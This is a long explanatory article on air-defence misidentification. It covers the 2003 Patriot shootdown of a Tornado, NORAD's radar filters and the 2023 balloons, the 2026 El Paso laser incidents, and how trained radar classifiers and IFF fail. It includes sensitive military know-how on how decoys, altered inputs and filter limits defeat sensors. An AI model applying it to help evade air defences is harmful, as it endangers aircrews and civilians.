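At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force aircraft, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

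The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

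As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, attributes this to Patriot's worldwide deployment against missiles with widely varying flight characteristics. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

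The board published its findings in May 2004, and US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, announced its own the same month. Central Command said that a failure of the Tornado's transponder had caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, found no negligence, and charged or disciplined nobody.

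The RAF board agreed that the transponder had a fault and that the crew had complied with its rules. But it treated the transponder as one of several contributory factors:

- **Rules of engagement.** They were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile.
- **Communications.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider air picture that might have shown the track to be friendly.
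- **IFF codes.** The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 question, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.
- **Training.** It concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms.
- **Airspace planning.** The planners had not taken the positions of Patriot batteries into account when they set the return route.

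The board also examined why nobody had noticed the faulty transponder. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew had to know about the fault to use them.

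The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than the other factors. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have replied to a Mode 1 interrogation either. The codes would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4.

Without a Mode 4 reply, the Tornado was only an unidentified aircraft. The broad criteria caused it to be classified as a missile, and the rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire. Central Command was right that a working transponder would have prevented the shot, and the board said the same about a Mode 4 reply. But repairing Tornado transponders would have left the next friendly aircraft with a different fault exposed to the same rule. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, gave Parliament much the same account as the board, listing the IFF failure, the wide criteria and the rules of engagement together (Caplin, 2004).

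The published recommendations are narrower than the findings. The board and the RAF commander who reviewed its work called for better cockpit warnings, an IFF check after every take-off, and closer coordination of airspace. None of the eight recommendations in the summary is to tighten the missile criteria, which were part of an American system. The board asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

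The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A landing aircraft may match a missile's path for only part of its descent. The rule could also require a track to stay inside the envelope for, say, 20 seconds before the label changes. With a minute to decide, the crew would still have had 40 seconds to act, although a faster missile might leave no time to wait.

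### Slow objects and speed filters

A rule can assign a type only to objects that the radar's software keeps. Birds, clouds and other slow objects produce so many echoes that operators usually filter them out by speed. General Glen VanHerck, who led the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian air-defence organisation, called these speed filters "velocity gates" in a briefing transcribed in Erickson's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). According to FlightGlobal, NORAD's radars also filter by size and altitude. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, said in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered data can overwhelm operators, so they remove whatever does not fit the threats they expect.

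A speed filter can also hide fast aircraft if it works on Doppler shift, which depends only on motion towards or away from the radar. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, at 70 degrees to the radar's line of sight, approaches at only 100 × cos 70° = 34 metres per second. A filter that removes everything below 40 metres per second would delete its echo.

NORAD's filters had let some surveillance balloons pass. Four had approached or crossed the United States undetected at the time, according to Erickson's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023). After American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, NORAD adjusted its filters to show smaller and slower objects. Fighters then shot down an object off Alaska on 10 February, another over the Yukon on 11 February and a third over Lake Huron on 12 February.

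The Lake Huron object shows how little operators could tell from radar about the objects they were now detecting. On the afternoon of 11 February, NORAD found a contact about 70 miles north of the US border and sent F-15 fighters to investigate. The pilots could not find it before dark, and the radar operators lost it over Montana. Several hours later, an intermittent contact appeared farther east, approaching Wisconsin. In Erickson's transcript, VanHerck says this was probably the same object, though he had not confirmed it.

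F-16s intercepted the object the next day. It was drifting with the wind, so the pilots passed it at high speed and had little time to look at it. *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes cockpit recordings in which one pilot says "I wouldn't really call it a balloon", and a pilot later decides to call it one. VanHerck said the object was so small that a radar-guided missile would have been less likely to hit it, so the pilots used a heat-seeking one.

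Nobody had labelled these objects hostile. VanHerck could order an attack on his own authority if an object committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent, but these had done neither. President Joe Biden gave the order because the objects were a hazard to civil aviation and he could not rule out surveillance. Four days after the last shootdown, he said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions. He also said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response*, 2023); the radars were showing more of what was already there.

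Later evidence supports that assessment. Task & Purpose reported that the object shot down on 11 February may have been an Illinois hobby club's balloon. In May 2026 the Pentagon released a video of the Lake Huron shootdown. Trevithick describes it as showing a roughly spherical object bursting, with a line hanging below it. Canadian police had recovered a module from a maker of weather equipment but could not be certain it came from the object. Sean Kirkpatrick, a former head of the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, said in April 2026 that all three had been balloons.

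Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's deputy commander, told Canadian members of parliament that small, slow objects with low radar cross-sections were hard to detect, track and categorise (House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence, *NDDN Committee Meeting*, 2023). VanHerck said that NORAD's new settings improved both the detection and categorisation of tracks, but officials still could not identify the three objects before fighters shot them down. He said that fighters had previously pursued radar contacts that NORAD later attributed to birds or weather, or could not explain.

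One possible compromise is a filter that keeps slow objects only if they are above 6 km, which would remove most birds and still show high balloons. It would also hide a small drone flying at 100 metres, so a radar used to protect a border or base against drones needs different settings.

### The party balloon near El Paso

Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the US border with Mexico in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. In February 2026, the government used a laser near El Paso, Texas, against an object that officials believed to be a Mexican cartel's drone. Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered the airspace around the city closed for ten days, but reopened it within hours.

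The Trump administration said that cartel drones had crossed the border and the military had disabled them. Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that a US official told NPR the object now appeared to have been a metal-coated party balloon. Other outlets reported the same but disagreed about who had fired the laser and whether it had hit anything.

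DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026) cited several sources who said that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the civilian border agency, shot the object down after the military trained its staff. The weapon was reportedly a LOCUST laser on loan from the Army (Altman, 2026, *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense*). But a US official told Fox News that the military had shot down the balloon (*US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion*). According to an Associated Press story in CFJC Today, *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), CBP fired the laser but hit nothing.

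In most accounts, CBP fired the laser. It is less certain whether the laser hit a balloon, and DefenseScoop (2026) later referred to several balloons instead of one. After a classified briefing in March, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that the laser's use did not appear to have countered any specific drone threat (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Demands Federal Agencies Immediately Address Coordination Failures, Aviation Safety Risks*, 2026). In a letter, Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) asked three inspectors general to investigate and noted that the administration considered the incidents classified. In June, Congressman Gabe Vasquez was still seeking an official report (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*, 2026).

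Without the sensor data, nobody outside the government can tell which feature misled the operators. Speed and echo strength could easily have done so, since a metal-coated balloon may match a small drone on both. Motion relative to the air is a better test. If the wind at the object's height blows at 6 metres per second and the object moves at 6.2 metres per second in the same direction, it is almost certainly drifting. A drone hovering in that wind has no ground speed, so it is moving at 6 metres per second relative to the air. This test fails in calm weather, when the operators need a camera or a radar that can detect rotors.

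On 26 February the military used a laser against another object about 80 km southeast of El Paso. This time the object was a drone, but it belonged to CBP, which had not told the military about the flight. Better type rules would not have prevented that mistake, because the military had correctly classified the object as a drone but misidentified whose it was.

Simply raising the threshold for firing is risky because real drones are dangerous. In September 2026, military officials said a laser at the U.S.-Mexico border had taken down 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026).

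### Fitting the rules to the local threat

The invented figures illustrate the Tornado board's argument for narrower criteria. If the enemy has only fast missiles that dive steeply, the narrow envelope catches all of them and no aircraft. The wide envelope then adds no protection and puts 1,000 aircraft at risk. The Defense Science Board similarly criticized Patriot's procedures, displays and software as suited to heavy missile attacks and a poor match for the campaign in Iraq.

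But a local rule depends on good intelligence about the enemy. If the enemy buys slow missiles with a shallow dive, the narrow envelope will miss them, and the crew may learn of the change only when a missile destroys the crew's radar. NORAD's old speed filters had the same weakness. They kept birds and clouds off the screen but also hid the balloons.

Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, found that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying Seersucker cruise missiles in 2003, according to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003). Part of the difficulty is that such missiles can stay below the radar's line of sight, and a better envelope cannot help classify an object that the radar has not detected.

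An enemy who learns the limits of a rule can also fly just outside them. Biden kept NORAD's new policy on unidentified objects secret so that adversaries could not use it to evade the defences.

A battery could use the narrow envelope to assign the missile label and the wide one only to alert the crew. In the example, 60 of the 100 missiles would receive the label immediately. The other 40 missiles and the 1,000 aircraft would go to the crew for further checks. These objects are slower, so the crew would have more time for the tracks that the rule is least able to separate. From 30 km away, a missile flying at 700 metres per second arrives in 43 seconds, while an object at 250 metres per second takes two minutes. The arrangement would still fail if alerts were so frequent that the crew stopped checking them.

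Speed filters can likewise hide echoes from the screen while the radar still records them. Melissa Dalton, a senior Pentagon official who briefed reporters alongside VanHerck, said knowledge of the 2023 objects might help the military re-examine earlier cases it had overlooked. Analysts can do that only if the system stores the echoes it hides from operators.

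## Assigning a type with a trained model

An engineer can set limits for speed and dive angle by hand, but a radar image of a vehicle contains thousands of brightness values, and no short list of limits separates a tank from a troop carrier. A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns to assign types from labelled examples. Its designers choose the examples, so they still have to anticipate what the sensor will detect.

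### From a radar image to scores

Chrabot (2026), in *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression*, trained a small classifier to distinguish three Soviet-designed vehicles: the BMP-2 and BTR-70 troop carriers and the T-72 tank. The radar images came from MSTAR, a public American collection from the 1990s. Each image combines echoes recorded at many points along an aircraft's path.

The classifier's first layer slides 32 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, across the image and records how well each patch matches each filter. Each of the next two layers does the same with the previous layer's output, so its filters respond to larger patterns. The software then reduces each of the last layer's 128 maps to a single number. It calculates a score for each of the three types by adding up these numbers with a different set of weights.

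The filters and weights start out random. During training, the software calculates the scores for an image of known type and adjusts every weight slightly to raise the correct type's score relative to the others. It goes through all the training images many times, 60 in Chrabot's case.

Most classifiers then turn the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. If type i has the score sᵢ, its share is

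pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the types on the list. Scores of 4 for the T-72, 2 for the BMP-2 and 1 for the BTR-70 give 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

The formula turns any three numbers into positive figures that add up to 100%, so having that form does not make these figures reliable probabilities. Training also tends to inflate the highest figure. Even after the classifier ranks the correct type first in every training image, training can still reduce the measured error by scaling up all the scores. Doubling the scores in the example raises the T-72's figure from 84% to 98%, although the image provides no additional evidence.

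### Checking the percentages

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects it labels with 80% confidence, 80% should be of the type it assigned. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) explains that calibration is separate from accuracy. If 30% of the objects near a base are drones, a model that gives every object a 30% chance of being a drone is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the drones from the other objects.

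To check calibration, testers run the classifier on objects of known type that it was not trained on and group the results by confidence. The table shows a hypothetical check on 1,000 objects.

| Objects | Average confidence | Correctly labelled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 450 (90%) | 8 points |
| 300 | 80% | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
| 200 | 55% | 100 (50%) | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of objects in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 8 points. The first row matters most to a missile crew. At 98% confidence, 10 of the 500 objects should have had wrong labels, but 50 did.

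The choice of groups affects the result. A well-trained model gives most objects a high confidence, so if each group covers an equal range of confidence, the lower groups are almost empty. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) therefore uses groups with equal numbers of objects.

The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number, T, before applying the softmax formula. With T = 2, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the T-72's share falls from 84% to 63%. The types stay in the same order, so the classifier makes the same mistakes with less confidence. Engineers choose T by testing values on a separate set of labelled objects.

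Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared standard calibration methods on MSTAR images, training their classifier on 10% to 100% of the available examples. Temperature scaling worked best across that range. Another method left a calibration error of 0.30 or 0.06 depending on a single setting, so a crew should not trust a confidence percentage just because it has been corrected.

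Calibration describes average accuracy, so even a well-calibrated classifier may not show which labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 tracks 80% confidence and labels 800 correctly. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores can't tell the crew which 200 tracks to check. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar problem in software that labels images pixel by pixel. Temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error and did not help the software select doubtful pixels for a person to review. Calibration also depends on the base rate, the share of each kind of object among all those the sensor sees, so calibration measured at a test range may not hold near an airport.

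### Objects outside the list

The softmax shares always add up to 100% across the types on the list. If the list contains only three types of armoured vehicle and the radar image shows a bus, the classifier still divides 100% among those three types. A classifier with only missile types on its list could only have classified the Tornado over Kuwait as a missile.

Reporting "unknown type" whenever the highest share falls below, say, 90% catches unfamiliar objects only if they receive low shares. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that unfamiliar objects can differ from the training examples in so many ways that it is hard to generalise about them. The formula can also give them high shares, because it only compares the listed types with each other. A bus that slightly resembles a tank and does not resemble the troop carriers at all can receive a share of 98% for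 the tank.

Measuring how far an object lies from the known examples works better. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies this method to drones, using the radio signals they send. A trained model converts each signal into a set of features, and the examples of each known drone form a cluster. The software measures a new signal's distance from the centre of each cluster, adjusted for the cluster's spread, and rejects the signal if the nearest cluster is too far away.

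In an invented example with two radar measurements, known quadcopters spread the echo by 5,000 hertz on average, with a standard deviation of 500, and fly at 15 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A new object spreads the echo by 3,000 hertz and flies at 27 metres per second. It is four standard deviations from the average on the first measurement and three on the second. If the two measurements vary independently, its distance from the quadcopter average is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

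The drone study sets the limit at the average distance of a type's examples plus three standard deviations. If the quadcopters' measurements follow normal distributions, this limit is about 3.2, so the software rejects the new object. It would also reject about 0.6% of genuine quadcopters. The software then collects the rejected signals and looks for groups that may be new types.

*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines the ideal classifier as one that assigns the correct type to every known object and labels everything else "unknown". The hardest cases are unfamiliar objects that closely resemble a known type. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that classifiers often assign such objects a known type with high confidence, and that methods based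 on a single score threshold fail to reject them. Their tests included photographs of aircraft.

The paper also found that a more powerful model can make the problem worse. A plausible reason is that a model trained to ignore small differences within a type will also ignore the small differences that set a new type apart. The paper's method tests whether there is enough evidence for the particular type proposed, instead of applying one threshold to all types. It substantially reduced false acceptances without rejecting more of the known objects.

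An output of "unknown type" is useful only if the crew treats it as missing evidence, since an object that matches no known aircraft may be an enemy's new missile or a hobby club's balloon.

### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Chrabot measured the effect of one kind of shift, image compression, which radar operators use because the raw data can exceed what a radio link can carry. He trained a classifier on uncompressed images, which take up 64 bits per sample, and tested it without retraining on 300 new images compressed in various ways.

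| Compression method | Bits per sample | Vehicles correctly typed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 89.3% |
| JPEG2000, for still images | 3.9 | 89.7% |
| JPEG2000 | 1.0 | 57.7% |
| HEVC, for video | 3.5 | 88.3% |
| HEVC | 1.4 | 48.0% |
| BAQ, for raw radar echoes | 8.1 | 85.3% |
| BAQ | 6.1 | 82.7% |
| BAQ | 4.1 | 58.3% |

With 300 images, chance moves these percentages by two or three points, so it cannot explain a fall from 89.3% to 48.0%. Guessing among three equally common types would score 33%. An earlier version of the classifier scored 86.0% on uncompressed images and 47.7% on the most heavily compressed HEVC images, so the later improvements made almost no difference at that level of compression.

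The amount of data left after compression is a poor predictor of accuracy. At about 4 bits per sample, the classifier scored 89.7% with JPEG2000 and 58.3% with BAQ, a method that satellites apply to raw echoes rather than finished images. Replacing the compression software on a data link could therefore make a classifier much less accurate, even if the classifier itself is unchanged. Chrabot did not retrain the classifier on compressed images, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

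Compression can also create false detections. In another of Chrabot's tests, on a radar image of the port of Vancouver, JPEG2000 at 2 bits per sample preserved 91% of the original detections but added about 1.5 false ones for every original detection.

The viewing angle is another common source of shift, because even a small change can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 260 contributions to recognizing objects in radar images. Accuracy on MSTAR under its standard conditions is now so high that the benchmark hardly separates good methods from better ones. But the same kinds of model often do worse when the radar's downward angle changes, the vehicle carries different equipment or another sensor takes the image.

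A model may also learn a pattern that exists only in its training set. If all the tanks stood in one field and all the troop carriers in another, the model could score well by recognising the fields rather than the vehicles. Zhou and colleagues see larger and more varied image collections as part of the solution. MSTAR has 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, while ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese collection, has 194,324 images of 40 types.

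In *Refining Roadside 4D Radar Vehicle Classification Using Point-Cloud Dispersion*, Alsakabi, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) compared a commercial radar's built-in classifier with a nearby camera at a city junction. The radar labelled 48.6% of 26,081 observations as motorcycles and 49.0% as cars, while the camera recorded 1.2% motorcycles and 85.7% cars among 3,467 observations. Vehicles could not enter or leave the road between the two sensors' fields of view, so both should have recorded much the same traffic. Distance may have caused the difference, since motorcycle labels became more common farther from the radar, where it receives fewer reflections from each vehicle.

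The mismatch is strong evidence of a fault, but it does not give an error rate, because nobody had an independent record of each vehicle's type. The sensors also covered different distances, 11 to 135 metres for the radar and 1.5 to 13 metres for the camera. Both sensors counted observations instead of vehicles, so a vehicle that stayed in view for longer counted more often.

That gap also limits the fix that Alsakabi and colleagues tried. They measured how widely the radar reflections from each vehicle were scattered and averaged the result over 100 frames, or about five seconds. With this method, the error in telling cars from motorcycles fell from 52.1% to 42.7%. But they had to score the method against the radar's own labels, which they had found implausible, so a perfect score would have meant reproducing the radar's mistakes.

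### Wrong labels in the training data

People and software also make mistakes when they label training examples. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, studied the effect of such mistakes using radar echoes from a steel buoy and the surrounding sea. They deliberately mislabelled some of the training echoes, then tested the resulting models on correctly labelled ones. In the first version of the experiment, every echo was equally likely to be mislabelled. In the second, the probability varied from echo to echo, as it would if faint echoes were harder to label. In the third, the probability depended on the echo's true type, as when an analyst repeatedly mistakes small boats for buoys.

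Standard training performed markedly worse as the share of wrong labels grew. The standard penalty for an example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled type. If p is 90%, the penalty is 0.1. If p is 1%, it is 4.6, so a wrong label that contradicts strong evidence has a large effect on the model's weights. Zang and colleagues replaced this penalty with 1 − p, which can never exceed 1. With two types, each equally likely to be mislabelled, their model still performed well as long as fewer than half the labels were wrong.

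A model can tolerate more wrong training labels when there are more types, provided the errors are spread evenly among them. Suppose there are six types and 60% of the labels are wrong. Within each type, 40% of the examples have the correct label and only 12% have each of the five wrong ones, so the correct label is still the most common. With K types, this holds until the share of wrong labels reaches (K − 1) ÷ K, or 83% for six types. Experiments with echoes from six types of drone fitted this pattern.

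Consistent errors do more damage. If more than half of the small boats in the training data are labeled "buoy", the model will learn to classify small boats as buoys despite the new penalty. The mathematical guarantee also assumes unlimited training data. The method became less robust in rough seas, where waves hid more of the buoy's echo.

### From benchmarks to weapons

None of these experiments measured a weapon's error rate. Chrabot's vehicles were stationary, and the roadside radar was a civilian model. The review by Zhou and colleagues covers only static radar images. An air-defence radar follows moving objects and can observe each one many times, which may make it more accurate than a classifier that receives a single image. But its targets also include new weapons and opponents trying to deceive it, which standard benchmarks don't contain.

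The experiments are better evidence about causes. A classifier that scores well on familiar data can still fail when compression, angle or distance changes, and these changes affect military sensors too. A manufacturer that reports 95% accuracy therefore needs to state which sensor, processing software and objects the figure applies to.

### Learning tools for the F-35 and Aegis

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flown an F-35 fighter with a trained model that helped identify emitters. Emitters are sources of radio signals, such as radars and communications equipment (The Aviationist, *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability*, 2026). The model therefore uses signals that the other side transmits rather than echoes from the F-35's own radar.

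Lockheed Martin says the test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada was the first time such a model had put its own identification on a pilot's display in flight, and that the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters". Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. The company did not publish an error rate or the number of emitters in the test.

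The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing already analyses signals from around the world and sends out revised data files so that aircraft have information on new ones, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026). An update can take months for older aircraft but only hours for a growing number of systems, so how much the new tool could help depends on the aircraft. Lockheed Martin paid for the project itself, and The Aviationist found it unclear whether the tool was part of the F-35's current upgrades.

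The company also describes learning tools for Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes carried in 1988. According to Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), the Navy downloads data from a ship's missions and sends it to the company's AI centre. Specialists there use the data to update the "weights" files, which help the radar distinguish real threats from other tracks. The company says this takes hours instead of weeks. Lockheed Martin and the Navy want to move the processing onto the ships so that Aegis could learn in near real time.

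Fast updates are valuable when an enemy introduces a new drone, because labels will be wrong or missing until the classifier is updated. But Lockheed Martin acknowledges that rushed software updates could put a mission at risk. Its solution is to leave the certified software in place, change the weights and automate the tests. That removes some risks, such as a programming error that crashes the system, but new weights can still produce wrong labels because they determine which label a trained classifier assigns.

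Retraining a classifier to recognise a new emitter could make it worse at identifying others. In a hypothetical case, a classifier correctly identifies 990 of 1,000 signals from civil weather radars. An enemy then introduces a radar with similar pulses, and engineers retrain the classifier to recognise it. The new version identifies 95% of the enemy radar's signals but only 960 of the 1,000 weather radar signals. Testing it only on the enemy radar would not show that the number of mislabelled civil signals had risen from 10 to 40. Mixing old examples into the retraining data reduces this loss, and repeating the old tests shows how much remains.

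Automated labelling can also introduce consistent errors. As Breaking Defense notes, an unfamiliar signal may come from a new threat or from a well-known radar that has switched to another mode. A labelling tool that confuses the two will probably do so every time, like the analyst who takes small boats for buoys. A model retrained on those labels would repeat the mistake with high confidence. A person could catch it by checking a sample of the new labels before the next flight.

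Retraining also invalidates the calibration. A value of T that suited the old weights may leave the new ones overconfident, and a crew used to trusting labels above 95% would not know that those labels were now less reliable than their scores indicated.

If each ship updated its own weights on board, two ships could give the same track different types. Investigators also could not reconstruct how a ship had reached a wrong label unless it had stored the weights in use at the time. It would be safer for the ship to flag unfamiliar objects immediately but keep its existing weights until the new ones had passed the old tests.

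### Decoys and altered inputs

An enemy can also cause a distribution shift deliberately, using decoys or altered inputs. A decoy is an object built to resemble something else, usually something more valuable or more dangerous, and defenders typically use up missiles on it. An altered input is a real object's image or signal, changed so that the classifier misidentifies the object, which can cause the defender to miss a real attack.

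Armed forces have little reason to publish how often decoys fool their sensors, and error rates from real engagements are hard to find. Zhou and colleagues list deliberately altered inputs and electronic jamming among the difficulties that radar image classifiers still face. In Chrabot's figures, compression not designed to deceive such a classifier lowered its performance by 41 percentage points, which is indirect evidence of how fragile these classifiers can be.

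Deliberate changes to an image can do more harm than random ones of the same size. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel largely cancel out and typically move the score by 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000 = 0.05. If every change instead pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5, which would be enough to reverse the ranking in the example with scores of 4, 2 and 1. A classifier that passes a test with random noise may still fail when an opponent chooses the changes.

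This calculation assumes that the opponent can edit the image and knows the weights. In the field, the opponent would have to change the object or the signals reaching the radar, usually without access to the weights, and the effect would vary with angle and distance. Error rates from edited image files therefore probably overstate the danger to a working radar, though measuring by how much would require physical tests.

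One defence is to include altered examples in the training data, which helps most against the kinds of alteration the designers thought of. Another defence is to reject unfamiliar inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a method that examines the values in a model's second-to-last layer and rejects many altered images as well as unfamiliar ones. A good decoy is harder to reject because it closely resembles a known type, and Chen and colleagues found that ordinary rejection fails on such inputs.

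Comparing the label with a measurement that the classifier did not use is often more effective. For example, if a classifier labels an object a ballistic missile, the software can check whether the object's path follows a missile's falling arc. An aircraft holding a steady course fails this test, however closely its echo resembles a missile's. To fool the check, an opponent has to build something that also moves like a missile, which costs more than imitating an echo.

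Some decoys do pass for real targets. Above the atmosphere, a light decoy released beside a ballistic missile falls exactly as the missile does. Their motion differs only once they reach denser air, which slows the decoy more, and by then the crew has much less time to fire.

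## Finding out whose aircraft it is

A crew that has correctly identified an aircraft's type may still not know whose it is. Crews judge identity from coded radio replies, position reports over data links, flight plans, agreed return routes, and the aircraft's appearance or radar signature. Most of this evidence can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, so crews often suspect an aircraft only because nothing has shown it to be friendly. Early on 22 December 2024, several of these sources failed at once aboard the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg. Its crew mistook two American fighters for cruise missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other.

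### IFF questions and replies

An IFF interrogator sends its question at a frequency of 1,030 megahertz, and the transponder replies at 1,090. If the reply arrives a time t after the question and the transponder takes a time d to respond, the aircraft's range is

R = c(t − d) ÷ 2.

In the ordinary civil modes, the transponder waits 3 microseconds before replying, so a reply that arrives 136.3 microseconds after the interrogation comes from 20 km away. The software attaches the reply to a track at that range and bearing.

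Civil replies contain no secret, so anyone with the right equipment can imitate them. Mode 4, which NATO forces used for decades, added encryption. The interrogator sends a signal encrypted with a secret key that changes regularly. A transponder with the same key verifies the signal and replies with three short pulses after one of 16 possible delays. The key and the signal together determine the delay. An enemy who guesses the delay has a 1 in 16 chance of being right once and a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right four times in a row.

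An enemy could record a genuine Mode 4 interrogation and transmit it again, and friendly transponders would reveal their positions by replying. Mode 5, which replaced Mode 4 in American and most other NATO forces from about 2020, includes the time of day in the encryption, so a recorded interrogation soon expires. It also spreads the signal over a wider band, which makes it harder to detect or jam, and a reply can include the aircraft's own position. But the transponder and the interrogator need matching clocks as well as matching keys.

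A valid reply in either mode is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, if the software attaches the reply to the right track. An interrogator beam 4 degrees wide is 4.2 km across at a range of 60 km, and several aircraft may be inside it. An ordinary civil reply lasts about 20 microseconds, so the replies of two aircraft in the beam overlap if their ranges differ by less than 3 km. The software may therefore label an enemy aircraft as friendly when it is flying close behind a friendly one.

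### Why an aircraft may not answer

The absence of a reply has many possible causes, and most of them have nothing to do with hostility.

| Where the fault lies | Cause of the silence | Does asking again help? |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft | The transponder has failed or lost power, the likeliest explanation for the Tornado over Kuwait | No |
| On the aircraft | The crew has left the transponder off or on standby | Only if someone reaches the crew by radio |
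| On the aircraft | The transponder has the wrong key or, in Mode 5, the wrong time | No |
| On the aircraft | It is an airliner or a small drone and has no military transponder | No |
| On the aircraft | The wing or fuselage blocks the antenna during a turn | Yes, after the turn |
| In the air | A mountain or the horizon blocks the signal | Yes, once the path is clear |
| In the air | Jamming or another aircraft's reply drowns out the answer | Sometimes |
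| In the air | The transponder is busy answering another interrogator | Yes |
| At the interrogator | The equipment has failed or lacks the current key | No |
| At the interrogator | The beam or range gate covers the wrong place | Only after an operator moves it |
| At the interrogator | The reply arrives, but the software does not display it or attach it to the track | No |

Repeating the question helps only with random failures. Suppose a working transponder misses one question in five because it is busy or the signal is weak. The chance that it misses five in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if 2% of friendly aircraft have dead transponders, those aircraft will not answer however many times they are asked. A crew that hears nothing after repeated questions can rule out random misses, but not a broken transponder or, worse, a broken interrogator, which makes every friendly aircraft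 seem silent.

### Position reports, flight plans and recognition by sight

Data links provide a second way to confirm a friend. On Link 16, each aircraft and ship automatically broadcasts its position and identity in a PPLI (precise participant location and identification) message. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the Gettysburg, explains that this information reaches other units' screens without anyone having to speak. The software compares the reported position with nearby radar tracks and labels the matching one a friend.

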